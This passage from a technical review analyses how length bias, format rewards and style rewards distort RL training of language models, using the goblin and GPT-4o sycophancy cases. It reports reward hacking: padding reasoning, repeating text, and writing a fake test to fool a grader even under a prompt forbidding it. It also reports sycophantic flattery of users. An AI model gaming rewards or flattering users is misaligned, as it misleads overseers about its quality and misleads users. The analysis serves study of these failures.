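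None of the remedies tested worked on all three tasks. Balancing the preference data by length worked well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length stayed at 0.62 after balancing, and on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped training from converging on two of the three.

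### How well length corrections hold up

Later methods estimate how much of a reward model's score is due to length and subtract that part. The estimate depends on which responses are used to fit it. Suppose hard prompts get long answers with low scores and easy prompts get short answers with high scores, but for any single prompt the longer answer scores higher. Across all prompts, the two effects can cancel and leave no correlation between length and score, so a correction fitted to all the responses would subtract nothing. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so it would still favor the longer ones.

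*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines length bias using two published corrections and five reward models. One correction fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it, at a setting that removes the dependence on length in the pooled data. The experiment instead measures this dependence within each prompt, among the candidates from which the reward model picks the best. The paper treats the outcome as an example of a gap between what an audit of a reward model measures and what optimization exploits.

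Correcting a reward's bias toward short responses can also overshoot. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reuses a frozen critic, a network that predicts how well a response will turn out, as the reward for training on mathematics. Among correct responses, the critic's score fell from 0.92 to 0.61 as length increased, and training with no correction shortened responses by 35.2%. With three increasingly strong corrections, length changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The strongest correction removed the bias toward short responses completely, but lengthened responses by about as much as uncorrected training had shortened them. Neither change reflected better answers, so a designer cannot assume that the strongest correction is the most neutral.

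### When the answer grows and the reasoning does not

Recent models often write their reasoning and their answer to the user in separate blocks, so we can see where the extra length goes. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 base models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and everyday prompts together. A verifier checked answers to prompts with known solutions. For everyday prompts, such as writing tasks and casual questions, a reward model scored quality from −5 to 5.

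Without a length penalty, answers to everyday prompts grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length. The reward model scored the question and answer together, so longer reasoning may have had little direct effect on the score.

Zeng and colleagues added two penalties for these prompts. The first starts when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning and reaches −1 at a difference of 2,048 tokens. The second applies to answers over 1,024 tokens and subtracts 0.00025 for every token in the answer, up to a limit of about 1. The total is doubled, so length can lower the score by up to 4 points on a quality scale 10 points wide. With these penalties, reasoning and answers grew together, and answers were shorter than before.

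However, the growth in reasoning is weak evidence of better thinking, because the first penalty directly encourages longer reasoning. A response with 600 tokens of reasoning and a 2,000-token answer loses 2.16 points. Adding 900 tokens of reasoning, whatever they contain, cuts the loss to 1.00.

One run suggests that the policy can exploit this. Zeng and colleagues trained on everyday prompts alone, with the penalties in place, and both the reasoning and the answers became much longer after about 50 steps. They stopped the run at around step 150. In a sample from this kind of training, the reasoning block contained no meaningful reasoning. Mixing in mathematics and science kept the growth gradual, presumably because padding does not help with problems that have checkable answers. The comparison with and without penalties covers only length, so the penalties' effect on quality is unknown.

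### Paying for longer reasoning

Some designers reward longer reasoning directly, hoping the model will explore more approaches to a problem. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tried one reward for response length and another for the number of reasoning actions in a solution, up to a limit. It reports that models learned to exploit such rewards, a behavior it calls length hacking.

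*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments with a cosine reward, which penalizes a wrong answer less the longer it is. With enough training, the model exploited this reward by repeating itself to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions. When every attempt at a question fails, the rewards differ only by length, and repetition is the easiest way to add length.

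The remedy was a penalty on repeated n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive tokens. Two runs were compared on Llama3.1-8B after it had been fine-tuned on long reasoning from a stronger model. The run with the penalty scored higher on benchmarks and produced shorter responses. The penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves. A single deduction for the whole response doesn't indicate which tokens caused it.

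When accuracy was low, the pressure to lengthen was stronger, and the repetition penalty had to be stronger too. But low accuracy does not always push lengths up. Wang, Li and colleagues also used a cosine reward at low accuracy, and saw nine-token responses from Llama3.1-8B. The two models had different starting points, and the reward settings may also have differed. Either could explain the opposite results.

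### Dividing the loss by the length

Responses can also grow when the reward depends only on correctness, because GRPO averages over the tokens of each response. Ignoring clipping and the KL penalty, its update is

(1/G) Σ (Aᵢ/ℓᵢ) ∇ log π(oᵢ | q)

where ℓᵢ is the length of response i. In a group where half the answers are right, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The update gives each token of a 100-token wrong answer a weight of −0.01, and each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer only −0.001.

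To see how this affects length, suppose the policy makes just one kind of decision, whether to stop after the current token, and stops with probability h. A response of ℓ tokens contains ℓ − 1 decisions to continue and one to stop, so its log-probability is

(ℓ − 1) log(1 − h) + log h

The derivative with respect to the logit of h is 1 − hℓ. This is positive for a response shorter than the average length, 1/h, and negative for a longer one. Multiplying by the advantage gives each response's push on the stopping probability. With an average length of 550 tokens, the two wrong answers push as follows:

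| Wrong answer | Push without division | Push with division |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | −0.82 | −0.0082 |
| 1,000 tokens | +0.82 | +0.0008 |
| Sum | 0 | −0.0074 |

When a policy gives two wrong answers, one ten times as long as the other, penalizing the short answer makes the policy less likely to stop, and penalizing the long one makes it more likely to stop. These effects cancel if the penalties aren't divided by answer length. Dividing by length gives the short answer's penalty ten times the weight of the long one's, so wrong answers get longer.

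For right answers the signs are reversed, so the division makes them shorter. GRPO's advantages add up to zero in each group, so if right and wrong answers had the same lengths and shared one stopping probability, the two biases would cancel exactly. But a real policy's stopping probability can depend on what it has written so far, so it can learn to finish quickly on lines of reasoning that usually succeed and keep going on those that usually fail. We should therefore expect wrong answers to get longer relative to right ones, though average length may not rise.

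Two papers offer limited evidence that training can make answers longer. *R²PO* (2026) tested a model on 100 grade-school problems after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while right ones stayed at 212. The change is small and based on few wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone.

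### The Dr. GRPO correction

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified the bias while studying why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses kept getting longer during training. Many researchers had taken that growth as a sign of emerging reasoning skills. The paper's correction, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of each response's length. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation.

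"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Responses at first grew longer as the reward rose under both methods. They kept growing under GRPO after the reward began to level off, but Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the benchmarks much shorter. The early growth under Dr. GRPO suggests that some of the extra length was useful. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, so the comparison cannot show how much of the effect came from removing the division by length alone.

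The problem predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimization and found that all five divided the loss by response length, although the published objective does not. They suspect that developers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) object that a longer response also has more tokens to add up, so the numerator grows along with the denominator. They argue instead that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the final token, which makes the policy less likely to stop there. But a negative advantage also lowers the probability of every earlier decision to continue. Their explanation accounts for the 1 in 1 − hℓ but omits the hℓ. Predicting whether responses get longer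 or shorter requires both terms, which cancel in the example above unless the update divides by length.

Fatemi and colleagues' analysis of proximal policy optimization is more persuasive. At a common setting, the reward at the end of a response strongly affects only about the last 20 tokens, but the loss averages over all of them. If the final token's reward falls 0.5 short of the predicted value, the loss is about 0.1 for a 100-token response and 0.01 for a 1,000-token one. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5. Responses grew and the loss fell. The formula gives longer responses a lower loss in this case, so the fall doesn't prove that the loss caused the growth. The growth is still striking, because every response earned the same reward.

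### No neutral choice

Length still matters under Dr. GRPO. Without the division, the condition in *Cliff* holds for the simple model, so responses still lengthen when right answers are longer than wrong ones. The paper argues that the policy is then only amplifying a correlation already present in its own responses. In July 2026, *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*, by Ding and colleagues, examined whether any method can avoid this. The two wrong answers above show why being unbiased conflicts with being length-invariant. The true gradient of expected reward has ten times as many token terms for the longer answer, and evening out the two answers' contributions changes the direction of the update.

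Dividing by length changes the direction of the policy update, but it lowers the success rate only under some conditions, which Schwab (2026) works out in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*. In one example, a policy succeeds in 100 steps 80% of the time, succeeds in one step 10% of the time, and fails in 100 steps 10% of the time. Dividing by length favors the one-step success so strongly that it takes probability mainly from the long success, and the failure rate rises. With these starting probabilities, the failure rate rises only if the long outcomes are at least 33 times as long as the short one.

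Schwab also simulated a small branching task with 32 random seeds. After 512 rollouts, the average reward had risen by 0.021 without the division and fallen by 0.004 with it. After 8,192 rollouts, the version with the division was ahead, at 0.971 against 0.955. Schwab built the task to exhibit the problem, so this recovery is a good reason not to judge a method by its first updates. Neither example involves a language model.

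The practical advice is inconsistent. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes gradients noisier. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) adopts it for images crowded with objects, where the correct output is long and dividing by length would weaken the training signal for it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends averaging within each response first to remove the bias that Dr. GRPO addresses, but this is the step that Dr. GRPO removes. The guide's sounder advice is that developers should read the averaging code in their training software, since the published equations often don't show which method is used.

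### Telling useful length from padding

*What Broke &amp; Why* uses rising response length with flat accuracy as its warning sign. This check needs no extra computation, but it can miss padding that appears alongside real improvement. Comparing the lengths of correct and incorrect answers to the same problem helps. Fatemi and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averages 3,518 tokens on the MATH-500 problems it gets right and 11,519 on those it gets wrong, but much of that gap could exist because hard problems need more work and also cause more mistakes.

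For open-ended writing, where there is no correct answer to check, developers can compare rewards at equal length, as in the 20-token bands. When too few responses overlap in length, they can use a regression instead. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) expresses each response's reward and length in standard deviations from the reference model's average for that prompt. It then fits a straight line of reward against length over the trained model's responses and subtracts the slope times the length from each reward. If the slope is 0.3, a response two standard deviations longer than average loses 0.6 standard deviations of reward. A gain that remains after the subtraction is unlikely to come from padding alone. But the method can be too strict, because it also removes the credit for length that added useful detail.

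Changing the training gives stronger evidence than adjusting the scores afterward. If replacing each response's length in the loss with a constant stops the growth without reducing accuracy, the loss was producing padding. Training with a reward for length alone tests the reward model. If the learned reward produces no better results, the policy has learned little from it except to write longer answers. To test a single response, a developer can delete part of the reasoning and let the model finish from there. If the answers stay just as good over many such deletions, the deleted text was probably padding.

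## Format rewards earned without doing the task

A format reward depends only on the form of a response, such as whether it has a boxed answer, tags around the reasoning or a valid tool call. A policy can earn one with a handful of tokens, far fewer than the hundreds it takes to pad an answer.

The format reward is usually the easiest term to earn. The prompt often specifies the required format, the same few tokens pass the check on every problem, and a wrong answer in a box earns as much format reward as a right one. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which formatting tokens often dominated optimization.

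A format reward that a model can earn without doing the task is not always harmful. Once every response is in the right format, they all earn the same format reward, so it cancels out. The reward becomes harmful when useful work risks breaking the format, because the safest way to earn it is then to skip the work.

### Guessing or acting

Suppose an agent answers multiple-choice questions about a video. It can guess at once, or it can first use a tool to look more closely. A guess is always well formed and is right 25% of the time. A rollout that uses the tool breaks the format 20% of the time, and malformed output scores zero. Otherwise it is right 40% of the time. With 1 point for a correct answer and F for correct format, the average rewards are

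guess: F + 0.25

act: 0.8 × (F + 0.40) = 0.8F + 0.32

| Format reward | Guess | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.12 |

Acting produces correct answers more often than guessing in every row, 32% against 25%, but guessing gets a higher average reward once the format reward exceeds 0.35. If a share q of rollouts act, the covariance formula gives that share's rate of change as q(1 − q) times the amount by which the average reward for acting exceeds that for guessing. With a format reward of 1, this rate is negative, so fewer rollouts act and the policy gets less and less practice with the tool.

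The threshold depends on how clumsy the policy is. If acting breaks the format with probability b and is otherwise right with probability a, and guessing is right with probability g, guessing wins when

F > ((1 − b)a − g) / b

If an agent broke the format only 5% of the time, the format reward could be as high as 2.6 before avoiding the tool earned more reward than using it. The danger is therefore greatest early in training, when the policy still makes many mistakes with the tool and has not yet learned to improve its answers with it. If well-formed tool use led to a correct answer 35% of the time instead of 40%, the threshold would fall from 0.35 to 0.15, not far above the 0.1 that seemed safe.

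### A model that stopped looking at the video

In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with a model that answers questions about long videos. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first receives a few widely spaced frames. It can then request more frames from one segment, request the frame number at a given time, or answer. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,392 examples taught it the syntax for these actions, and GRPO was supposed to teach it when to use each one.

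When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the number of actions dropped rapidly early in training. He and colleagues explain the drop in the same way as the example above, saying that a final answer, even a random guess, reliably earned the format reward, while an action risked a format error and a score of zero.

They dropped the format reward. A malformed action still ended the rollout with no accuracy reward, so the policy still had a reason to write actions correctly. Trained this way on Video-Holmes, a benchmark of questions that require searching for clues, the model scored 56.1% with an average of 10.2 frames. The original model scored 27.8% with 32 frames. The evidence against the format reward is the drop in actions. The accuracy gain does not measure how much the format reward lowered accuracy, because it also reflects the fine-tuning, the new actions and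 practice on the benchmark's own training set.

He and colleagues also tried giving the model a bonus of 0.2 for asking for a frame number at least once, whether or not its final answer was correct. This is close to a format reward because it depends on whether the action appears, not on whether it helps. The model's reasoning degenerated into repeated phrases about needing to understand the question, and it asked for the same frame number several times. The bonus explains why the model made a pointless request, but not why it repeated the request, since repeats earned nothing extra.

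Another version gave a bonus of 0.2 for each additional turn, up to 0.6, and training collapsed at around step 270. When only correct rollouts could earn this bonus, training collapsed even sooner, at around step 170, probably because when every answer in a group is correct, the number of turns is the only thing left to reward. The final design still limited the bonus to correct rollouts, but it mainly rewarded frame-number requests and gave zero to any rollout with repeated or inconsistent actions.

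### Why format wins on hard prompts

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, rewrite GRPO's update for a reward of 0 or 1. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability P, the update moves its reasoning toward the kind of reasoning that leads to correct answers, with a weight of

√(P / (1 − P))

This weight is 3 at 90% accuracy, 1 at 50% and only 0.1 at 1%. Zhou and colleagues call this a bias toward easier questions. The formula overstates the bias at high accuracy, because a policy that is right 90% of the time has few errors left to correct. In the idealized policy from earlier, accuracy changes at a rate of √(P(1 − P)), which is the same at 10% and 90%. But both expressions approach zero on the hardest questions, so the correctness signal there is weak by either measure.

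A format reward has no such difficulty. Suppose the policy solves a problem 1% of the time and writes half of its responses in the right format, and that only those can count as correct. For very large groups, the covariance formula gives these rates of change after division by the standard deviation:

| Format reward | Rate for correctness | Rate for format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.099 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.259 |
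| 1 | 0.029 | 0.491 |

Format improves almost three times as fast as correctness with a format reward of 0.1, and 17 times as fast with a format reward of 1. The larger reward also slows improvement in correctness to less than a third of its original rate, because variation in format increases the standard deviation used to normalize the rewards. The imbalance is greater in groups of eight, because most of them contain no correct answer.

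The first row matters too. Even with no format reward, the policy learns some format, because only well-formed answers can be correct.

### A rising reward with no progress

Training can look successful even when the model has learned only the format. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes a common setup with a small reward for format and a larger one for a correct answer, on problems the model cannot yet solve. The format score climbs to 1 while accuracy stays near zero. Verma says developers often post such curves online and ask whether they have found a bug. The software is working correctly, and the format reward is the only one the model can earn.

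Verma presents this as a general pattern, not a measured run. However, once every response is in the right format, they all earn the same format reward, which cancels out and so cannot explain why accuracy stays at zero. The policy is stuck because it never produces a correct answer, and it would also be stuck without a format reward. The lasting harm comes from whatever the policy gave up while learning the format, such as using a tool.

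Verma's remedy is to multiply the format score by correctness instead of adding it, so that a wrong answer earns nothing however neat it is. The reward curve then can't rise just because wrong answers are better formatted. Multiplying does not solve the cold start, because the product is always zero on a problem that the policy never solves.

### Strict formats and weak base models

Penalties for bad format can do more damage than rewards for good format. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten base models on mathematics with GRPO. Base models are trained to predict text, with little or no training in following instructions, so many of them often fail to put the answer in a box. The standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no format requirement. For comparison, the paper also trained two of the models with a reward of −1 for any response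 that broke the format.

Llama-3.1-8B, which struggled with the format, wrote increasingly long responses without becoming more accurate, and eventually collapsed. With the standard reward, its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%.

A single group shows what can go wrong. Suppose two of four responses are correct but lack the box, and the other two are wrong but boxed:

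| Response | Reward for correctness only | Advantage | Reward with strict format | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no box (two) | 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, boxed (two) | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

The format rule reverses every advantage in the group, so the update discourages the correct reasoning and reinforces the wrong reasoning. This fits the paper's explanation that the penalty applies to many correct attempts before the model has learned the format.

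Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, yet it also did worse under the strict rule later in training, and its reasoning became much shorter. The reversal above cannot explain this, since it requires many unboxed answers. The penalty may fall mostly on long reasoning, because a response that hits the length limit is cut off before it gives a boxed answer.

The comparison covers only two models, and its penalty of 1 is as large as the reward, so it is not a minor term by weight. The comparison is good evidence against strict format penalties for weak base models, but weaker evidence against the 0.1 reward that Mistral gave for format in *Magistral*.

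### Higher scores from boxes alone

Rewarding format alone can also raise a model's score, which makes the reward's influence harder to spot. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and rewarded any response that contained a non-empty box, even if the answer inside was wrong. After 300 steps, the model's score on MATH-500 had risen 13.8 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4.

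How could a box improve mathematics? Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. After 150 steps of training on format alone, it wrote code in 93% of its answers and its score had reached 71.4%. On balance it solved 110 more of the 500 problems than before, and 83 of these came from problems where it had switched from plain language to code. (Part of the gain had gone by step 300.)

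Shao and colleagues then withheld the reward from any response containing the word "python", and the format reward no longer helped this model. Code may have become more common because answers that used it were also more likely to end in a box, so rewarding the box favored code too.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from rewards unrelated to correctness, or got worse. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98% of its answers but was more accurate when it didn't. The format reward alone lowered its score, while the format reward combined with the ban on Python produced a gain of 8.9 points.

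Some researchers suspect that the Qwen models' training data included the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that rewards of this kind, including rewards for format alone, switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. A review, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports supporting evidence. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. The AIME results also fit this explanation. On the 2024 exam, format rewards raised the score by 10.3 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, which postdates the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

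Memorization is probably only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, offer a model of why spurious rewards can help even without contamination. Shao and colleagues, in a February 2026 revision, attribute the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which can amplify whatever the model already tends to do. That explanation is less necessary for a format reward, which reinforces a real pattern.

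### What a higher score proves

When a model trained with rewards for correctness and format improves on a benchmark, the correctness reward may not be the cause. Rewarding format alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score nearly half as much as rewarding correct answers did. The most direct check is to train the same model with the same settings but reward only format. Shao and colleagues also advise testing a method on several model families, because a method that works only on Qwen may be bringing out a behavior that other models lack.

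Format training can also be compared with prompting. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", without format training, it scored 64.4%, slightly more than after 300 steps of format training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that to support a claim that reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model when the original is given worked examples or asked to think step by step, since neither requires training.

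The score also depends on whether the grading program can find the answer. Verma evaluated a Qwen3 model with a limit of 512 tokens. Its reasoning used them all before it reached the boxed answer, so the program took a number from the middle of the reasoning and the model looked broken. When Verma raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, turned off the long reasoning mode and accepted only boxed answers, the trained model scored 90.5% and the base model 89.5%, a difference well within the noise for 200 problems. If a grader misses answers only from the untrained model, training that teaches the format will appear to have improved the model's mathematics.

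### Are format rewards necessary?

The best argument for a format reward is that a policy that never succeeds has nothing else to learn from. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the base model never solved. Two of them estimated the value of intermediate steps, and the experimenters ran these about five times longer in case they were slow to improve. All four stayed at zero success. On an easier version, where the model began with about 20% success, all four learned to solve it.

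When a policy earns too little correctness reward to learn from, a format reward helps only if bad formatting is the cause. If the policy solves 20% of its problems but rarely boxes the answer, learning to use the box lets its correct answers earn the correctness reward, which can then drive further learning. If it cannot solve the problems at all, it will learn only the format.

A model can still learn when most of its batches earn no reward. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model that earned no reward on about 70% of its training steps and was nearly dismissed as a failure. On the remaining steps the average reward was 0.48, so the policy still had a useful signal to learn from. An added format reward would have driven the update on any zero-reward step where the responses varied in format.

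The opposing view is that the correctness reward already enforces the format, because a grading program cannot credit an answer it cannot extract. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) rewarded an answer only if it was inside answer tags and exactly matched the reference. With a suitable prompt, the base model often produced the tags from the start, and it quickly learned to use them consistently. More complicated rewards were unnecessary and left room for reward hacking.

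*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to a more demanding format. Its model reasons in rounds, writes a summary at the end of each, and starts the next round with only the question and that summary. A response in an invalid format ends the rollout, and a rollout without a correct final answer earns nothing, so format needs no separate reward. With correctness as the only reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 29.5% to 50.9% on AIME 2024.

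However, that model had already learned the format through supervised fine-tuning, as had the one in *FrameThinker*. Fine-tuning can also lower the accuracy a model reaches after reinforcement learning. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short solutions before reinforcement learning. It started out more accurate than the model that skipped this step but ended up less accurate, and more fine-tuning widened the final gap. The short solutions may be the cause, since *InftyThink+* used long reasoning for its fine-tuning and still reported large gains.

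Rewarding a model for correct answers does not always make it learn the required format. In the GDPO paper's tool-calling experiment, one model was trained without dividing by the spread of rewards within each group. A large correctness reward dominated its training, yet 0% of its outputs ended up in the correct format.

Before training starts, a developer can find out which situation applies by sampling a few hundred responses and counting the correct answers that the checker fails to parse. If there are many, a more lenient checker or a clearer prompt may recover them without a format reward. If there are almost none, the model needs easier problems, because a format reward will not teach it to solve the ones it has.

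## Style rewards that spread beyond their setting

Format rewards usually apply to every training prompt, but a style reward may apply in only one setting, such as a personality that few users select. That reward is minor because it covers little of the training data, even if its weight is large. The style can still spread to the rest of the model's behavior, though designers expect it to stay in that setting.

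### OpenAI's goblins

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which adds instructions to the prompt. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality described the model as a playful, nerdy mentor, and OpenAI rewarded that style in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd side effect of that reward.

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked the model's responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

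The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as all the other traffic. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* reports OpenAI's figures for the change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
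|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Decrease |

OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. That percentage measures how common the preference was across datasets, but not how strong it was.

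OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

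OpenAI has not published the reward's weight, so it may have been large within Nerdy conversations. The 2.5% is the Nerdy personality's share of live responses, and its share of the training data could have been quite different. The growth figures also lack absolute rates, so it is hard to tell how often an ordinary user would have seen a goblin mentioned.

### How shared parameters spread a habit

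The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. OpenAI tracked creature words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt.

We would expect equal relative growth if training had made "goblin" more likely in every context. An update that adds δ to the word's logit everywhere multiplies its probability by about e^δ in every setting, as long as the word remains rare. With a δ of 1.1, a rate of 0.3% under the Nerdy prompt becomes 0.9%, and a rate of 0.004% elsewhere becomes 0.012%. The word becomes more common elsewhere but remains just as concentrated in the Nerdy personality.

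The live traffic does not fit such a uniform shift. Mentions under the Nerdy personality grew about 40-fold (δ = 3.7), while mentions under the default grew only 1.64-fold (δ = 0.5). Two releases differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't refute the measurement from training. But it suggests that much of the habit remained tied to the prompt, and that it spread more to playful personalities than to businesslike ones.

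Like brevity, a stylistic tic can fit answers to many prompts, so it can spread more easily than mathematical skill. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a small GRPO experiment on multiplication. Correct answers to different prompts had a coherence of only 0.03, meaning they pushed the model in nearly unrelated directions, while an exploit that worked on every prompt pushed it in a consistent direction.

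Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, directly tested how mentions of goblins spread across system prompts. They generated answers that all mentioned goblins, fine-tuned small models on them under one system prompt, and then tested the models under that prompt and others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. For three other training prompts, the rates averaged 63.8% under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts.

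One of the prompts tested was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. Goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under it than under the other prompts, so the habit hardly spread. A reward tied to a distinctive personality therefore does not necessarily affect the whole model. In OpenAI's case, the spread may have depended on the model's other training.

Zhao and colleagues found that earlier training can make a habit spread more widely. They first taught the goblin habit without a system prompt, then continued training under the three prompts. Mentions reached 72.8% under the training prompts and 68.0% under others. The first stage alone had produced 46.4% under the other prompts, so the second stage added about 22 points there. When the second stage was the only training, the rate under other prompts was 0.4%. Earlier training on a different behavior could also widen the spread,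 though less consistently.

They explain these results with a default persona, the model's usual assistant behavior, which influences its responses under every prompt. Training under a prompt that produces internal activity similar to the default persona's changes that persona, while training under a less similar prompt can leave it mostly intact. Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviors tended to spread less when the training prompt was further from the default persona, with a correlation between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

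Penalizing changes to how the model responds without a system prompt gives more direct evidence. In the "helpful assistant" experiment, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly to 61.0%.

These goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but Zhao and colleagues also observed transfer under GRPO. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems under a single programmer prompt, with a grader the model could fool by writing its own test function. Afterward, the model used this exploit in 49.8% of its responses under that prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to hack the reward. No stage reused the model's outputs as training data, so shared parameters are enough to spread a rewarded behavior. But the exploit earned as much reward as a correct solution, so a mild stylistic preference might spread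 less.

### How reused outputs keep a habit alive

Model outputs can also carry a habit into later training, because developers often use one model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning of the next. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward made creature words more common, responses containing them entered the fine-tuning data, and training on that data made the model even more likely to use them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin". Further investigation identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as related tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

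Copying by itself preserves a habit without strengthening it. If a model trains on an unfiltered sample of its own responses to the same prompts, the average update is

E[∇ log π(o | q)] = Σ ∇π(o | q) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. For the habit to grow, something else has to change, such as which responses developers keep. If they keep responses with a tic twice as often as responses without it, a habit in 1% of responses reaches about 2% after one round of training and nearly 4% after two.

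A habit can also spread if developers reuse a model's responses as training data without the prompt that produced them. Suppose 10% of the reused responses were written under the Nerdy personality prompt, and 40% of those mention creatures. If the prompt is left out, about 4% of the examples train the model to mention creatures in ordinary conversation. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the prompt with the responses or how it selected them.

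GPT-5.5's behavior fits the reuse explanation but does not confirm it. Training began before OpenAI had found the cause, so the model may have been trained with the faulty reward as well as on the contaminated data. To separate the effects of the reward and the data, OpenAI would need to train one version with only the reward removed and another with only the data filtered.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

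A year earlier, OpenAI had a more serious problem with a reward meant to reflect what users liked. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and the model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory.

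Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had kept the model from becoming too sycophantic. The new reward probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes rate agreeable responses more highly.

The covariance formula shows how changes to the reward can be safe separately but harmful together. Suppose flattery has a covariance of −0.03 with the original reward, so training reduces flattery. Two changes to the reward each add 0.02 to that covariance. With either change alone, the covariance is −0.01 and flattery still declines, but with both it is +0.01 and flattery grows.

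OpenAI did not publish the weights or results from training without the ratings, so the account does not show how much the new reward contributed. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put more of the blame on feedback, saying the update had focused too much on short-term reactions.

### Scope, detection, harm and repair

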